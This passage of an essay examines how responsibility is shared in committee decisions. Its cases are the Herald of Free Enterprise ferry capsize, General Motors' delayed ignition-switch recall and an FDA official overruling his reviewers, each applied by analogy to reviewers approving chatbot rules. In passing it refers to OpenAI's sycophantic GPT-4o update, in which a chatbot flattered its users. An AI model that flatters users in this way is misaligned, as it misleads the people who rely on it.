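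The last two probably should not escape responsibility so easily. They still endorsed a harmful rule, and if the company counts the votes only at the end, Puppe's test treats all five as causes. Jiang and Naumov's result also depends on people acting in a known order. If the departments all sign at the same time, no department has an earlier refusal to add its own to, so this method may not identify anyone.

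The method is more useful for failures to assign a task. Jiang and Naumov mention a conference paper that nobody reviewed. The reviewer is responsible if the chair assigned one; otherwise, the chair is second-order responsible. A manager who circulates 200 pages of chatbot rules without asking anyone to check the parts about minors is in the same position as a chair who assigned no reviewer.

### What a reviewer who disagrees should do

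The BGH did not have to decide how much a dissenting director must do, because none of the directors had tried to bring about a recall. But a director clearly should have done more than vote. One director at the company usually got his way, but if the others outvoted him, the decision went to the chairman of the supervisory board. A director who wanted a recall could have tried to win over two colleagues so that the decision would go to the chairman.

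When a reviewer votes against a rule, her vote is not one of those that passed it. Satzger adds that she should not be criminally liable merely because her presence allowed the committee to take a valid vote, since that would make voting no absurd. She can still be at fault for not explaining her objection. If a safety reviewer knows that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations, and votes against a rule that makes conversations longer without telling anyone why, her colleagues miss information that might have changed their minds. According to Lütge and Mukerji, people who understand a problem that others have missed have a responsibility to explain it to them.

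How much a reviewer must risk depends on how serious the harm is. The Mainz court thought that the spray directors should have accepted damage to their careers, given how ill the customers were. A reviewer who fears for her job is still responsible for how she chooses among her options, as Thompson's sea captain is. The BGH required each director to make full use of his rights within the company. That gives little support to a general duty to go public after losing a vote, though a reviewer may have other reasons to do so.

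Abstaining is harder to judge because it can mean several things. In the Mannesmann case, a supervisory board member abstained from the vote that approved an unlawful bonus for executives. The BGH held that his abstention could count as a yes, since he agreed with the payment. Satzger considers this an exception. An abstainer normally declines to support the decision, and removing any number of abstentions doesn't change the result. But if a no vote would have blocked the decision, the abstainer may be responsible for failing to cast it. Where silence counts as approval, a reviewer who wants to stay neutral consents unless she says otherwise before the deadline.

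Some reviewers argue against a rule, lose and then vote yes, perhaps to keep the peace or to be heard next time. Their votes count like any others, and Thompson's reply to the excuse from alternative cause still applies. A reviewer who traded her vote for an age limit has a better answer, because she can argue that she made the rule safer. One who changed her vote only because the result was settled gained nothing for the users and may have removed the only sign that anyone objected.

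An employee who votes against a rule and then helps to carry it out is in a different position from one who only votes against it. Companies could hardly function if every outvoted employee refused to cooperate, and with most rules she can cooperate in good conscience. But if she knows that the rule is likely to cause serious harm, her no vote does not excuse her for helping to carry it out. The court could not establish that the heads of the spray company's subsidiaries had voted at the meeting, but they became co-perpetrators by adopting the decision in their own companies. An engineer who objects to a dangerous rule and then trains the model to follow it must defend the training as a separate act.

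A reviewer who resigns before the vote avoids approving the rule, but the committee may lose its best-informed opponent. Resigning afterwards does not undo a yes vote. One scholar objected that the BGH's approach would absurdly bind retired managers and spare new ones. The court replied that a former manager must still do what an outsider can to prevent the harm, and that a successor normally takes over the duty along with the job. By analogy, a reviewer who resigned over the diet rule should at least tell her successor what she knew, and he has to press for the rule's repeal once reports of harm arrive, even though he did not vote for it.

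## The Herald of Free Enterprise and blaming the company itself

The leather spray directors met, discussed the illnesses and decided against a recall, so the German court could judge each of them on that decision. Prosecutors had no such meeting to cite after the British car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987. Many people at the ferry company had each done something wrong, but the criminal court refused to add their faults together. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses this disaster to open his case for corporate responsibility, meaning responsibility that belongs to the organisation itself.

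### The open bow doors

On the evening of 6 March 1987 the ferry left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes. A British government summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, puts the deaths at 193, of which the official inquiry had confirmed 188.

Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, found fault with several of the crew. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun saw them open but did not think closing them was part of his duties. The chief officer was supposed to make sure they were closed, but company orders also required him on the bridge before sailing. He left the car deck believing the assistant bosun was on his way. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were closed because nobody had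 told him otherwise.

Sheen was at least as critical of the managers ashore. In 1983 another of the company's ferries had sailed with its doors open, also because an assistant bosun had fallen asleep. Captains later asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, but managers dismissed the request. After the disaster the company fitted such lights within days. Sheen concluded that everyone in management shared responsibility and that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

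### Why the manslaughter trial collapsed

The inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing in 187 cases, and in June 1989 prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. In *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, explains what went wrong at the trial.

Mr Justice Turner ruled that a company could, in principle, commit manslaughter, although an English judge had held the opposite in 1927. But in October 1990 Turner directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individual defendants, and the trial collapsed.

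Under the rule he applied, a company was guilty only if somebody who counted as its "directing mind and will" was personally guilty. In 1957, Lord Denning compared a company to a human body, in which directors and managers are the brain and ordinary employees are "nothing more than hands". The leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass*, limited the directing mind to very senior people. A Tesco branch had charged more for washing powder than its poster promised, and Tesco successfully blamed the branch manager for failing to supervise an assistant. The House of Lords held that the manager, although he ran the shop, was not part of the company's directing mind.

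Turner also refused to add together the faults of different people. If a captain, a superintendent and a director had each been somewhat careless, the company could be guilty only if one of them was individually guilty of manslaughter.

The evidence against the senior defendants was weak partly because the bad practice seemed normal to those who followed it. The law then required prosecutors to show that a reasonably prudent person in the defendant's position would have seen an obvious and serious risk of sailing with the doors open. The company's captains testified that the risk had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines said they took different precautions, but did not call the company's system obviously dangerous. The Law Commission thought this evidence would have caused difficulty even if the judge had been willing to add up different people's faults. A developer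 whose competitors also skipped a safety test could make a similar defence.

The rule favoured large companies. The first company that an English court convicted of manslaughter, in 1994, was a small activity business whose managing director was clearly its directing mind, so his conviction settled the company's guilt too. At a large company, a board could protect itself by making nobody responsible for safety. A group representing the ferry victims' families called this an "impenetrable defence", since no directing mind would have failed in a duty it had never been given. Under the *Tesco* decision, most reviewers of a chatbot rule would have counted as the company's hands rather than its directing mind, however much their approval mattered.

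Prosecutors could still use health and safety law, under which a company can be guilty even if no one has identified a guilty director. They did so after the Clapham rail crash of 1988, which killed 35 people. But a company commits those offences by failing to take proper care, whether or not anyone dies, and respondents to the Law Commission's consultation complained that the fines did not reflect the deaths.

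### How British law has changed

Under the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. The way senior management ran those activities must be a substantial element in the breach. According to the Act's official notes, guilt no longer depends on finding a guilty individual. Guy Bastable, a lawyer quoted in *Extract from an article on corporate manslaughter act 2007*, says a court can now combine the failings of several senior managers. Jurors may also consider attitudes and accepted practices that encouraged the breach, so Sheen's finding of sloppiness would now be directly relevant to the verdict.

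Prosecutors have rarely used the Act. Roper (2022) argues that the most likely reason is the complicated way authorities enforce it, not its drafting. The Act also applies only when someone dies. If a British teenager died after following a chatbot's advice, prosecutors could examine how the developer had organised its review, but they would still have to prove that the failings were gross and caused the death.

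Parliament took a different approach to fraud and other economic crimes. Since December 2023, a company has been guilty of such a crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) explains that a senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in decisions about all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, whatever their job title. A head of policy who approves the rules for all of a developer's models might well qualify, while a lawyer who checks one chapter probably would not.

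Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (2026) noted in February that no publicised case had yet used this rule. Parliament still extended it to all crimes in section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The section came into force on 29 June, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). An article on Mondaq explains that prosecutors need not show that the company authorised the crime or knew of it. Good compliance procedures are no defence either, which Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, considers a reason for businesses to review their governance at once.

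This reform makes it easier to treat a manager's crime as the company's, but somebody must still have committed the crime. It would not have changed the outcome of the ferry prosecution, because the judge found too little evidence against any of the senior defendants. The 2007 Act covers deaths caused by failures spread across management, and the senior-manager rule extends the company's liability to crimes by managers below the board. A committee that passes a harmful chatbot rule may fall outside both, since most harms are not deaths and approving a bad rule is not usually a crime.

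### Pettit's argument for corporate responsibility

In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit gives three conditions that make any agent fit to be held responsible. The agent must face a choice between options that are morally better and worse. It must be able to understand the options and judge them. And it must have enough control to act on its judgement.

The ferry company seems to meet these conditions. It could fit warning lights or leave captains to guess whether the doors were shut, and people's lives depended on the choice. Its managers could have learned from the captains' requests and from an earlier sailing with open doors. The company could also change its ships and orders, as it showed by fitting the lights quickly after the disaster. It therefore had what it needed to choose better, even though no individual's failure was serious enough for a conviction.

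Pettit allows companies excuses, as we do with people. An agent is less to blame, though not blameless, if a choice is unusually hard to judge or its control is impaired. If the whole industry had overlooked the danger, the ferry company would have a partial excuse, though a weaker one after the 1983 sailing.

It is puzzling how a company could meet the condition of control, because it acts only through people, who already control what they do. Pettit compares the company's control to the heat in a sealed flask of boiling water that cracks. One molecule happens to strike the weak spot, but the heat of the water made it almost certain that some molecule would. On the ferries, an assistant bosun's sleep determined which ship sailed with its doors open, and when. But by running many sailings with no reliable check, the company made it likely that somebody's lapse would eventually have that result.

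Pettit gives a shorter version of the argument in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*. He argues that corporations are "conversable" agents, roughly meaning that others can address them and hold them to what they say, and that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible. Companies do behave this way. When OpenAI accepted responsibility for its sycophantic update, it spoke as a company and invited others to hold it to its words.

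### Three reviewers and the discursive dilemma

Pettit uses what he calls the discursive dilemma to answer the objection that a company's judgement is just what most of the relevant people in it think. In this dilemma, a group's majority opinions contradict each other even though each member's own opinions are consistent.

Suppose three reviewers agree that they should block a chatbot rule if it permits sexual talk and minors can reach the chatbot. The lawyer thinks the wording permits sexual talk, but trusts the age checks to keep minors out. The engineer knows that teenagers get past the age checks, but reads the wording as allowing nothing beyond mild romance. The safety reviewer thinks the wording permits sexual talk and that minors can reach the chatbot.

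| | Does the rule permit sexual talk? | Can minors reach the chatbot? | Should we block the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Safety reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

No reviewer has made a mistake in logic. But if a regulator asked the committee to justify its decision, the committee would have to say, based on its recorded majority votes, that the rule permits sexual talk, that minors can reach the chatbot, that these two facts together are enough to block the rule, and that the committee should not block it.

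The committee can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two factual questions and drawing the conclusion from the answers. It would then block the rule, although two of its three members think it shouldn't be blocked. Or it can vote only on the final question and let the rule through, without agreed reasons for the decision. Whoever chooses the questions therefore determines the result, perhaps without realising it.

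Voting on each question separately is not always safer. The earlier rule passed that way even though every reviewer wanted to reject it, because any one defect was enough for rejection but no majority agreed on any particular defect. Here rejection requires two facts together, and a majority accepts each one, so separate votes lead to rejection.

Changing the voting method does not remove the difficulty. In 2002 Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved that no method can do all of the following for a group deciding on two claims and on whether both are true:

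- accept any consistent combination of opinions from the members
- treat all members equally
- settle every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question
- always produce complete and consistent answers

Majority voting has the first three properties, so it fails on the last. To be consistent, a group will usually have to let its answer to one question depend on its answers to others. It may then hold a view that most of its members reject, as the committee does when it blocks the rule. Pettit concludes that such a group has, in a limited sense, a mind of its own.

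He does not think a formula is enough. In the groups he has in mind, members take a preliminary vote, notice that the answers conflict and decide which to revise. The lawyer might learn from the engineer that the age checks fail and change her vote. A majority would then block the rule for reasons it could state.

This part of the argument is more convincing for a company whose committee meets, compares reasons and corrects itself, because that committee makes judgements as a body. A company that sends a long document to several departments and counts silence as consent may never compare their answers. By Pettit's test, it would then be less capable of judgement, so the sloppiest companies might have the best excuse. Pettit's partial answer is that holding companies responsible can push their members to organise themselves better. He compares this to the way parents often treat children as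 responsible before they fully are, because it helps them to become so.

The example also shows that a court can miss a committee's failure when it refuses to add up individual faults. If the safety reviewer is right, the lawyer was wrong about the age checks and the engineer was wrong about the wording, though each mistake may have been reasonable for someone in that job. Together, the three reviewers knew enough to see the danger, but the committee never combined their knowledge, so it passed the rule.

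### Whether a company has a mind to blame

In 1846 the English judge Lord Denman said that a corporation could not commit crimes such as perjury or offences against the person, because these came from a "corrupted mind". Many people still have a similar intuition. A company cannot feel guilt or go to prison, and any remorse it expresses is a statement that somebody drafted.

Pettit's conditions for holding a company responsible require judgement and control, but not feelings. That seems right if the purpose is to make the company explain itself and change. It is less satisfying if blame is supposed to make the wrongdoer suffer by recognising the wrong, which a bereaved parent might reasonably want from a person but which no company can do.

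The objection has less force when the fault is carelessness than it would if someone accused a developer of intending the harm. The Law Commission pointed out that manslaughter by gross negligence is a crime of neglect, and that it is much easier to say that a corporation failed to meet a standard than that it had a particular state of mind. Nobody has to find a corrupted mind in a ferry company to see that it had no reliable way of knowing whether its doors were closed. Approving a chatbot rule without checking whether minors can access the chatbot is the same kind of failure.

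### Who pays and who escapes

A company cannot go to prison, so courts usually fine it, and people ultimately pay the fine. Disaster Action, a group that represented victims' families, told the Law Commission that the larger the fine, the more likely it was that shareholders, workers, consumers or taxpayers would pay. Shareholders have a fairly weak complaint, because they would have kept the profits from cutting corners, but an employee has a much stronger one if she loses her job over a rule she never saw.

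This argument is more about which penalties to use than about whether the company is responsible. Disaster Action also suggested "equity fines", which a company pays in new shares instead of cash, and a form of probation for companies. The Law Commission at first thought fines were sufficient, but later recommended that courts be able to order a company to correct what had gone wrong, and the 2007 Act includes that power. Complying with such an order also costs the company money, but the money goes towards repairing the fault. The New Mexico judgment against Meta similarly combined payments with orders to change the product.

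A more troubling problem is that the people involved may escape. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter* says that individuals cannot be prosecuted for the 2007 offence, even as accessories. *About corporate manslaughter*, from the workplace safety regulator HSE, stresses that directors and others remain liable under health and safety law and the general criminal law. But once a company has pleaded guilty and paid, prosecutors and journalists have less reason to keep asking who dismissed the captains' requests.

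Some respondents to the Law Commission preferred personal liability, which they thought would do more to keep those in charge of dangerous activities careful. The Commission replied that when a badly organised company causes a death, it is often hard to find an individual at fault, especially if the fault is a failure to act. That fairly describes the ferry case, but companies partly create this difficulty themselves. The official inquiry into the 1987 King's Cross underground fire, which killed 31 people, criticised London Underground for having no one person in charge of overall safety. If a company has to assign that duty to someone in advance, investigators at least know whose conduct to examine first.

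Thompson's objection to blaming only the organisation applies here. Doing so would put the manager who dismissed the warning lights on the same level as a steward who served tea, and would give that manager's successor little reason to behave differently. Blaming only individuals tends to put too much blame on junior employees, because they are often the easiest to identify. The Law Commission found a widespread public feeling that the law should not put all the blame on junior employees when their employers might be at least as culpable.

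List and Pettit agree that corporate responsibility should not replace individual responsibility. In *Group Agency* (2011) they argue that the company is responsible for what it did as an organisation, while its members are responsible for how they designed it, for their part in its decisions, and for carrying those decisions out when they could have refused. Blaming the company need not reduce anyone else's blame. If the members' shares of responsibility don't account for all of the harm, the company can still be responsible for the rest.

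Pettit also worries that if only individuals could be held responsible, people could organise a company so that it profited from causing harm while each of them had a good excuse. The ferry victims' families had made much the same complaint about boards that make nobody responsible for safety. A company has less to gain from such an arrangement if it will be held responsible anyway.

In the case of the three reviewers, the lawyer would have to explain why she trusted the age checks without asking the engineer, and the engineer would have to explain why he read the wording so narrowly. The safety reviewer would have to show that she told them what she knew. The company would have to explain why it let the three vote without comparing their reasons, and whoever designed the vote that way could not simply blame the company.

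## General Motors' ignition switch and knowledge split between committees

The three reviewers in the last example knew enough between them to see the danger, but nobody combined what they knew. Much the same happened at the American carmaker General Motors (GM) for about ten years, and people died. In February 2014 GM began recalling small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, because of a faulty ignition switch. Its board asked Anton Valukas, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people in about 70 days, and GM released his report that June.

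### What the switch did

The Cobalt's ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring, a pothole or the driver's knee could move it from Run to Accessory, which powers little more than the radio, while the car was on the road. The engine then cut out and the driver lost power steering and power brakes, which made a crash more likely. The airbags also stopped working.

Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that a single engineer approved the switch although it fell far below GM's own specification. The people who later investigated the Cobalt did not learn this until 2013.

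### Ten years of investigations

GM's engineers knew from the start of production that the car could stall while moving. In 2005 one of them hit the key with his knee during a test drive and the car shut off. GM classified his report as an annoyance, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the record of a June 2014 hearing.

That label determined what the committees discussed. A carmaker has to fix a safety defect, but it may reasonably ask whether fixing an inconvenience is worth the money. Engineers prepared possible fixes for two committees. Valukas (2014) explains in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that one committee included engineers from across the vehicle's systems, who were supposed to recognise when a problem in one part of the car affected another. A presentation to that committee in March 2005 listed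 two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself.

MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that the committees rejected fixes as too costly. GM instead sent dealers a bulletin telling them to warn customers against hanging too many objects from their keys. An earlier notice to dealers had mentioned a possible "stall", but the bulletin avoided the word because GM considered it "hot", meaning it could suggest a more serious safety problem.

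In April 2006 Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved a version that was harder to turn but kept the old part number. GM's rules required a new number for any change in a part's fit, form or function. Airbag failures fell sharply in later cars, and investigators could not understand why, because they believed every car had the same switch.

People outside GM connected the ignition switch to the airbag failures sooner. Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, did so while investigating a 2006 crash that killed two teenage girls. According to a congressman at the hearing, Young's report sat in the GM legal department's files for about six years, and only a legal assistant opened it. GM staff noticed in 2007 that airbags were failing in Cobalts. Documents show one engineer was due to present the problem to colleagues that May, but he later did not remember working on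 it. Another investigator had no deadline and put the case in a queue with his other cases.

By 2011 GM's staff knew that the switch might be to blame, and its outside lawyers had warned that a court might award punitive damages for the delay. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took two switches apart and saw that they were different. GM took another ten months to order a recall. A group of decision-makers considered the matter in December 2013 but did not order one. Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, testified that the group had not received all the information.

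### The nod, the salute and the missing notes

Valukas recorded two habits that GM's staff had named. In the "GM nod", which Barra described to him, everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan that no one intends to carry out. In the "GM salute", a person crosses their arms and points at other people to show that the responsibility belongs to someone else.

Committees made both habits easier, because an engineer working alone on a faulty part would have had nobody to point to. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes Valukas's finding of "a troubling disavowal of responsibility made possible by a proliferation of committees". In a passage that appears in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), he wrote that the switch had passed through an "astonishing number" of committees, but he could not identify any actual decision-maker.

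The first investigation, which GM closed in 2005, is the clearest example. Valukas told the House hearing that he found no notes explaining the closure. Everyone at the meeting said that somebody else there was responsible for closing it. Without a record of the decision, he could not establish who had closed the investigation or why, even though he could question the attendees.

Some employees also had reasons to keep quiet. One told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to press safety issues because he believed GM had pushed his predecessor out for doing so. Valukas also reported that employees were generally nervous about putting safety concerns in writing. Fear of losing his job partly excuses an employee for saying little, but it is a weaker excuse for letting colleagues believe he has no concerns.

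### Who knew what

According to Law360 (2016), the parties in GM's bankruptcy case agreed that at least 24 employees, including engineers, senior managers and lawyers, knew of the switch defect. Answering questions from members of Congress, Godown (2014) wrote in *GM's Responses to Additional Questions* that no single person at GM had been involved in all the events. Both statements can be true, because each employee may have known only part of what happened. Whether ignorance excuses any of them depends on what that person did not know.

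The engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to Accessory disabled the airbags. Valukas does not report that anyone on the committees knew either. Somebody at GM presumably knew, since the company had designed the car. The committee of engineers from different systems existed to find such connections, so its members were ignorant of something they were supposed to discover.

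The engineers also had reason to worry without knowing about the airbags. A driver who suddenly loses the engine, power steering and power brakes in traffic is in danger whether or not the airbags work. In October 2005 a GM employee was driving a Chevrolet Impala home when it hit a pothole at 45 miles per hour and stalled, and the car behind had to swerve around her. She wrote to colleagues that this was "a serious safety problem" and that she was "thinking big recall". GM recalled that model in June 2014. Not knowing about the airbags may explain why the engineers underestimated the danger, but not why they saw stalling as only an inconvenience.

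The federal safety regulator, NHTSA, also missed the connection, even though a report it had commissioned stated it explicitly, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*. Similar evidence about other shipping lines helped the defendants in the ferry trial. NHTSA's failure helps GM's engineers less, because they were investigating their own company's car.

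DeGiorgio's case is different because he knew about the 2006 change and his colleagues did not. Investigators asked him about it four times over the years, and he told them that nothing had changed. Fortune (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that DeGiorgio claimed, even under oath, not to remember authorising the new switch. If he had really forgotten, that might excuse his later answers, but not his keeping the old part number in 2006, when he knew about the change. He conceded to Valukas's team that he should have changed the number.

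The colleagues who questioned him have a good but incomplete defence. They asked the right person the right question, and he gave a false answer. But they could see that crashes had become much less deadly in later cars, and they could have checked his answer by taking two switches apart, as the family's expert did.

Other people at GM failed to ask questions that needed no special knowledge:

- A committee member in 2005 could have asked what else stops working when the key is in Accessory.
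- Whoever closed the first investigation could have asked who would reopen it if somebody died.
- A lawyer settling a claim could have asked what the police had concluded about the crash.
- A manager could have asked who was in charge of the airbag investigation and when it would finish.

The junior lawyers have some excuse. ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, points out that junior lawyers tend to rely on the normal chain of command unless they are almost certain there is a problem. That is a reason to expect more of their seniors, who could have raised the alarm at less risk to themselves.

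### Ignorance that a committee makes for itself

The philosopher Holly Smith, in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), discussed a doctor who harms a patient with an outdated treatment because he has not kept up with his medical journals. When he treats the patient, he believes he is doing the right thing. The fault lies in his earlier failure to inform himself, which Smith called a "benighting act".

GM's committees repeatedly worked in ways that kept people from learning about the danger. Nobody took notes, so later investigators could not learn why their predecessors had closed a case. Staff labelled the stall a matter of convenience, so the committees debated costs when they should have asked who might be hurt. Avoiding the word "stall" made readers less likely to ask hard questions, and, by Valukas's account, nobody re-examined earlier decisions. A member who took part in these habits and later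 pleads ignorance helped to cause that ignorance.

A serious objection to this draws on the philosopher Gideon Rosen's argument that people are culpable for what they do in ignorance only if the ignorance results from something they did while knowing it was wrong. An engineer who joined a committee that had never taken notes may not have thought that was wrong. If so, he is blameless on Rosen's view, however careless he looks afterwards.

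Some people at GM have no excuse even on this strict view. Someone who agrees to a plan without intending to carry it out knows at the time that the agreement is empty, and usually knows that colleagues are relying on it. Whoever left "stall" out of the bulletin because the word might alarm people was also choosing what readers would learn. The engineers who sincerely believed that a stall was only inconvenient are a harder case. Rosen would excuse them, while Thompson would not if their ignorance was negligent. Thompson's standard seems better suited to people whose job is to find defects, because under Rosen's, an engineer who never wondered about safety would have a better excuse than one who wondered and did too little.

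Committee members need not be equally to blame. A new member inherits the committee's methods, while the chair can change them and so has more of what Thompson calls design responsibility. A member who asked for minutes and was refused has a real excuse for not knowing what earlier meetings decided.

Committees that approve behaviour rules can create the same kind of ignorance. If a developer uses the category "tone" for an instruction to keep talking to distressed users, reviewers may ask only whether the chatbot sounds kind. Some of OpenAI's testers similarly treated their unease about GPT-4o as a matter of tone and style.

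### Deaths, dismissals and the settlement

GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch and later acknowledged 15. The compensation fund it set up under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to the fund's final report, which Insurance Journal covered in December 2015. GM paid $594 million for those claims. The fund had received 4,343 claims in total, and CNNMoney (2015) reported that the fund rejected 349 death claims.

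The fund awarded compensation for 124 deaths. That figure does not establish how many people the switch killed, because Feinberg's team made no technical evaluations and disregarded drivers' own negligence, as Autoblog (2015) noted. GM's first count was probably too low. At the House hearing, Representative Morgan Griffith complained that it covered only crashes in which an airbag had failed. It therefore included one of the two girls killed in Wisconsin but left out the other, who had been in the back seat, even though a stalled engine could have caused the crash.

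GM dismissed fifteen employees and disciplined five more, according to General Motors' *GM Receives Extremely ‘Thorough,’ ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Valukas Report* (2014). The dismissed employees worked in the legal, engineering, quality and public policy departments, and included a vice president and a senior lawyer. Barra said they had failed to act or had not acted urgently enough.

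In September 2015 GM settled with federal prosecutors, who had accused it of wire fraud and of a scheme to conceal the defect from NHTSA. It agreed to give up $900 million and accept an independent monitor. It also admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA and the public from spring 2012 to about February 2014, according to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*. The prosecutors agreed to suspend the charges for three years and then ask a court to dismiss them if GM had kept to the terms. They charged no individuals (Bloomberg, 2015), and none would face charges under the deal, according to JURIST's *GM reaches $900 million settlement of criminal charges over faulty ignition switches* (2015).

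GM's directors also escaped personal liability. A Delaware judge dismissed a shareholder lawsuit because the plaintiffs could not show "red flags that the board consciously ignored", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *GM Directors Off the Hook; Court Nixes Investors’ Lawsuit Over Ignition Switch* (2015). The state's supreme court upheld the ruling in 2016. The legal test was bad faith, which is much harder to prove than negligence. The Race to the Bottom's *The Management Friendly Nature of Delaware Courts*, a critical commentary, compares such boards to ostriches because the directors had no duty to make sure that safety problems reached them. Morally, a board that hears nothing about fatal crashes for years should have to explain what it had done to make sure it would be told about them.

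### A report that the company commissioned

Valukas found that Barra and GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin, had not known of the defect during those years, and that there was no deliberate cover-up. He was not a neutral judge. He chaired Jenner & Block, one of GM's outside law firms, and Barra and the board had hired him, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal. He also represented GM against the prosecutors, who addressed their letter setting out the terms of the 2015 settlement to him and two colleagues.

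The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges". It accused him of omitting material showing that GM's top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the group added that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls and that GM had lost a leading court case on the issue. It also complained that Valukas had interviewed nobody about the choice of the weaker switch design in 2001. If the group is right, some senior people had less excuse for accepting the "convenience" label than he allowed.

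His finding of no cover-up also depends on his definition of a cover-up. He told the House hearing that he had looked for people who knew they had a safety issue and concealed it. An employee who withheld facts about what he considered an inconvenience would not count, so the mistaken label protected GM's staff from this accusation too. Anthony Foxx, the transportation secretary, was harsher after the settlement, saying that GM had "actively concealed the truth" (Michigan Public, 2015).

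Politicians objected that the blame had not reached people senior enough. Senator Richard Blumenthal told PBS that "firing a few underlings" was no substitute for accepting moral and legal responsibility. At the House hearing, Representative Diana DeGette pointed out that Barra had run product development from 2011 and that the safety staff had reported to her, directly or through others. An executive working on the airbag problem had reported directly to her for part of that time, but Barra testified that he never told her about it.

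Valukas is most credible where his findings embarrassed his client, as with the missing notes and the nod. He had a conflict of interest in deciding what the top executives knew, so that part warrants more caution. Even if Barra knew nothing, as he found, that does not settle what she should have asked. An executive in charge of safety staff can ask which investigations into deaths are still open, and for how long, without knowing about a particular switch.

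## The US drug regulator and an official who overruled the reviewers

Valukas never found out who had closed GM's first investigation, but we know who approved Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease. Peter Marks, a senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), approved it in 2023 and widened the approval in 2024, both times against his reviewers' advice. The FDA published his reasons and theirs.

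### How the FDA decides

A company that wants to sell a new treatment sends the FDA its trial results and details of how it makes the product. At the agency, doctors weigh the benefits and harms, statisticians check the analysis, pharmacologists study what the treatment does in the body, and other staff examine its manufacture. These specialists write memoranda recommending approval or refusal. The process resembles cross-functional approval, except that none of the specialists can block the decision.

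The FDA can also ask a committee of outside experts to discuss an application in public and vote on it, but the vote does not bind the agency. An official then decides and may disagree with both the committee and the reviewers. For Elevidys, that official was Marks, who ran the FDA's Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, which is responsible for vaccines and gene therapies.

The reviewers' memorandum, *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum* (Singer and Wang, 2024), is public, with a few words withheld. Its first page lists both reviewers' names above those of three supervisors. FDAnews' *CBER Director Says Muscular Dystrophy Gene Therapy Deserved Accelerated Approval* called the release of the director Marks's own 2023 reasons "unusual".

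### The first approval, in 2023

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one in 3,300 boys. Their bodies make little or no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need, and they typically lose the ability to walk at around 12 or 13. The dystrophin gene is too large to fit in the virus used to deliver genes to the muscles, so Sarepta Therapeutics, the maker of Elevidys, used a gene for a shortened protein, micro-dystrophin. Patients receive a single infusion.

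Sarepta applied for accelerated approval, which lets the FDA rely on an indirect sign of benefit, such as the amount of a protein in the muscles, if that sign is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in another trial. The dispute was over whether micro-dystrophin helped boys to move.

The best evidence came from a trial in which 41 boys aged four to seven received either Elevidys or a placebo. Researchers scored the boys' movement on the North Star Ambulatory Assessment. They found no benefit in the group as a whole or among the six- and seven-year-olds. But four- and five-year-olds who received Elevidys gained 4.3 points on average, compared with 1.9 for those on the placebo.

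In May 2023 the advisory committee voted 8–6 for accelerated approval, after families had shown videos of boys who seemed to move better once treated. Some members who voted yes were worried about the strength of the evidence. According to Pink Sheet's *Let's Go To The Video*, Marks had urged the reviewers to consider such videos, but they replied that the videos could not show whether micro-dystrophin was a suitable measure, and they still recommended refusal.

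Marks explained his decision in a *Center Director Decisional Memo* that June. He agreed with the reviewers about the product's safety and quality, and about the lack of benefit in older boys. He disagreed only about the four- and five-year-olds. Sarepta had not planned to test them separately, and he had micro-dystrophin measurements for only eight treated boys of that age. He still found the results compelling because higher levels of the protein went with better movement.

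He also had a medical reason for treating the younger boys as a separate group. Boys with Duchenne often improve until about the age of six and then decline, so a treatment might work only before the damage becomes irreversible. He argued that for such a serious disease, the FDA should accept a somewhat greater risk of approving a treatment that does not work, because it could otherwise keep an effective one from patients.

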